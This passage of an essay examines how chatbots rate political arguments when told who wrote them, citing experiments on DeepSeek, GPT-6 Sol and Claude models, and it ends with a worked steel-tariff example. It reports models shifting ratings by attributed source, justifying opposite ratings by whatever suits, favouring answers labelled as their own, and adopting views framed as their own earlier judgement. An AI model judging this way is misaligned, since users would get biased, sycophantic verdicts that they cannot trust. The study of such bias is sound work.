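DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The lower score seems to reflect a mismatch between the statement and its author more than a bias against Chinese authors. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors, which also counts against a simple bias.

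The models had written all the statements themselves and already agreed with nearly all of them, so naming an author could lower the ratings much more than it could raise them. The study is therefore better evidence that naming an author affects the ratings than that it usually lowers them.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered experiment designed to separate a dislike of a source from a poor fit between source and argument. Models rated the strength of six fixed texts on American, German and Swiss policy from 0 to 1. Each text appeared under different political letterheads, in separate conversations. Two of the texts made opposing arguments about AI policy in the United States, and GPT-6 Sol gave them these average ratings:

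| Argument | Under CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Under College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | 0.02 |

The difference between the ratings under the two names was −0.28 in one row and 0.02 in the other. The gap between the rows, −0.30, measures how much the effect of the name depends on the argument. A general markdown of CODEPINK would not explain this gap, because it would lower both of the group's ratings by a similar amount. Nor would one text being better written, because that would raise its ratings under both names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects of this kind above 0.05, Loi's reference size, on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. The much older GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 throughout, so newer models are not necessarily better in this respect.

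Loi thinks models should sometimes consider the source. When a reader can't verify a claim, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may lose donors and allies, which is some reason to take its argument more seriously. But this reasoning supports a higher rating for an argument from an unexpected source, and GPT-6 Sol rated the national-security argument lower when it was attributed to the anti-war group.

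In an earlier exploratory audit, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 treated a mismatch between an argument and the politician it was attributed to as a weakness in one case and a strength in another. A model that can do both can justify almost any rating. An argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing scored lower when attributed to a Social Democrat, because it seemed inconsistent with her party's views. An argument for reforming the limit scored higher when attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the case more credible.

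Loi proposes answering three questions separately: whether the source really made the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. A model would have been correct to flag doubt about whether CODEPINK wrote the national-security text, because the experiment had supplied the letterhead. But it should have reported that doubt separately, without changing its rating of the argument.

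Labels appear to matter less when an answer is clearly right or wrong. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (November 2026) told models that either they or another assistant had written the same answer. The models rated answers slightly higher when these were labelled as their own, but they corrected every wrong answer in the main comparison under either label. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models facing moral dilemmas adopted a view far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement, but the effect was much weaker in the newer models.

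Other cues can still change a model's verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to mostly non-political questions. The 2026 language models hardly reacted to a claim that most people preferred one answer, but attaching an invented citation to the better answer changed many verdicts. It may be sensible to mark down an answer for a fake reference, so the test would need real citations to show whether this is a fault.

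### Why a ranking of experts can go wrong

A chatbot asked to rank economists on tariffs may rank them by fame. Text about tariffs repeatedly mentions a few people, often with words such as "leading" or "influential", and a model learns those associations. It may also credit work to the wrong person. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10% more accurate at attributing quotations by White men than quotations by any other group. Some of this gap may reflect how often people repeat each quotation. Even so, an economist gets no credit when a model attributes their insight to someone better known. *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (Radu and Rocher, 2026) also describes this danger in careless human citation.

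An expert's affiliation can also affect the ranking, as Loi's letterheads did, and a model's preference for its own developer might extend to experts who work there. A political lean could make the ranking circular. A model that favours carbon taxes may rank the economists who support them higher, then cite their expertise as a reason to favour the tax.

Scoring experts' forecasts makes it harder to mistake fame for good judgement. Suppose a famous economist gave three events probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, while a little-known one gave them 70%, 30% and 20%, and only the first event happened. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.38 and 0.07, so the little-known economist did much better. Three forecasts are far too few to rank anyone, but they are some evidence about judgement.

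A user can also repeat Loi's experiment on a small scale by pasting each economist's argument into a new conversation, first without a name and then with the names swapped. One rating per version proves little, because ratings vary by chance, but a large difference that persists over several attempts must come from the names.

Spitale, quoted by the University of Zurich, advises treating language models as "useful assistants, but never judges". That seems too strict for questions with checkable answers, and most political questions involve some of these.

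### A steel tariff, taken apart

Suppose a user asks, "Should our country put a 25% tariff on imported steel?" All the figures that follow are invented.

A chatbot can reliably explain what a tariff is and that the importer pays it at the border. If it has the manifestos, it can usually report which parties support a proposed tariff. It can also calculate what the tariff would cost buyers for each job saved. A car contains 0.9 tonnes of steel at $800 a tonne, or $720 worth. If a 25% tariff raises the price of steel by the full 25%, each car costs $180 more. With a million cars sold each year, buyers pay an extra $180 million. If the tariff saves 2,000 jobs in steel towns, that is $90,000 a year for each job.

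The two assumptions in that calculation are the parts that a chatbot should report as disputed. Economists may disagree about how much of the tariff will reach car buyers and about how many jobs it will save. The cost per job depends heavily on both:

| Share of the tariff that reaches car buyers | 1,000 jobs saved | 2,000 jobs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| All | $180,000 | $90,000 |

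A good answer would give this range, explain the evidence for each estimate, and add what the table leaves out, such as job losses at firms that use steel or retaliation by other countries. The chatbot could also give its own forecast as a probability, so that someone can score it later.

Whether a steelworker's job is worth $90,000 a year to car buyers is a question about values, and a chatbot's answer is evidence only of the chatbot's tendencies. The same is true of its overall "yes" once the user has seen the reasons. A second chatbot's "yes" adds little, as with the nuclear policy discussed earlier.

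On these figures, the economists' dispute matters only to people who would pay between $45,000 and $180,000 a year to save a job. Whichever economist is right, anyone who would pay more can support the tariff and anyone who would pay less can oppose it. The people in between need better estimates of prices and jobs, which a chatbot's verdict doesn't provide.
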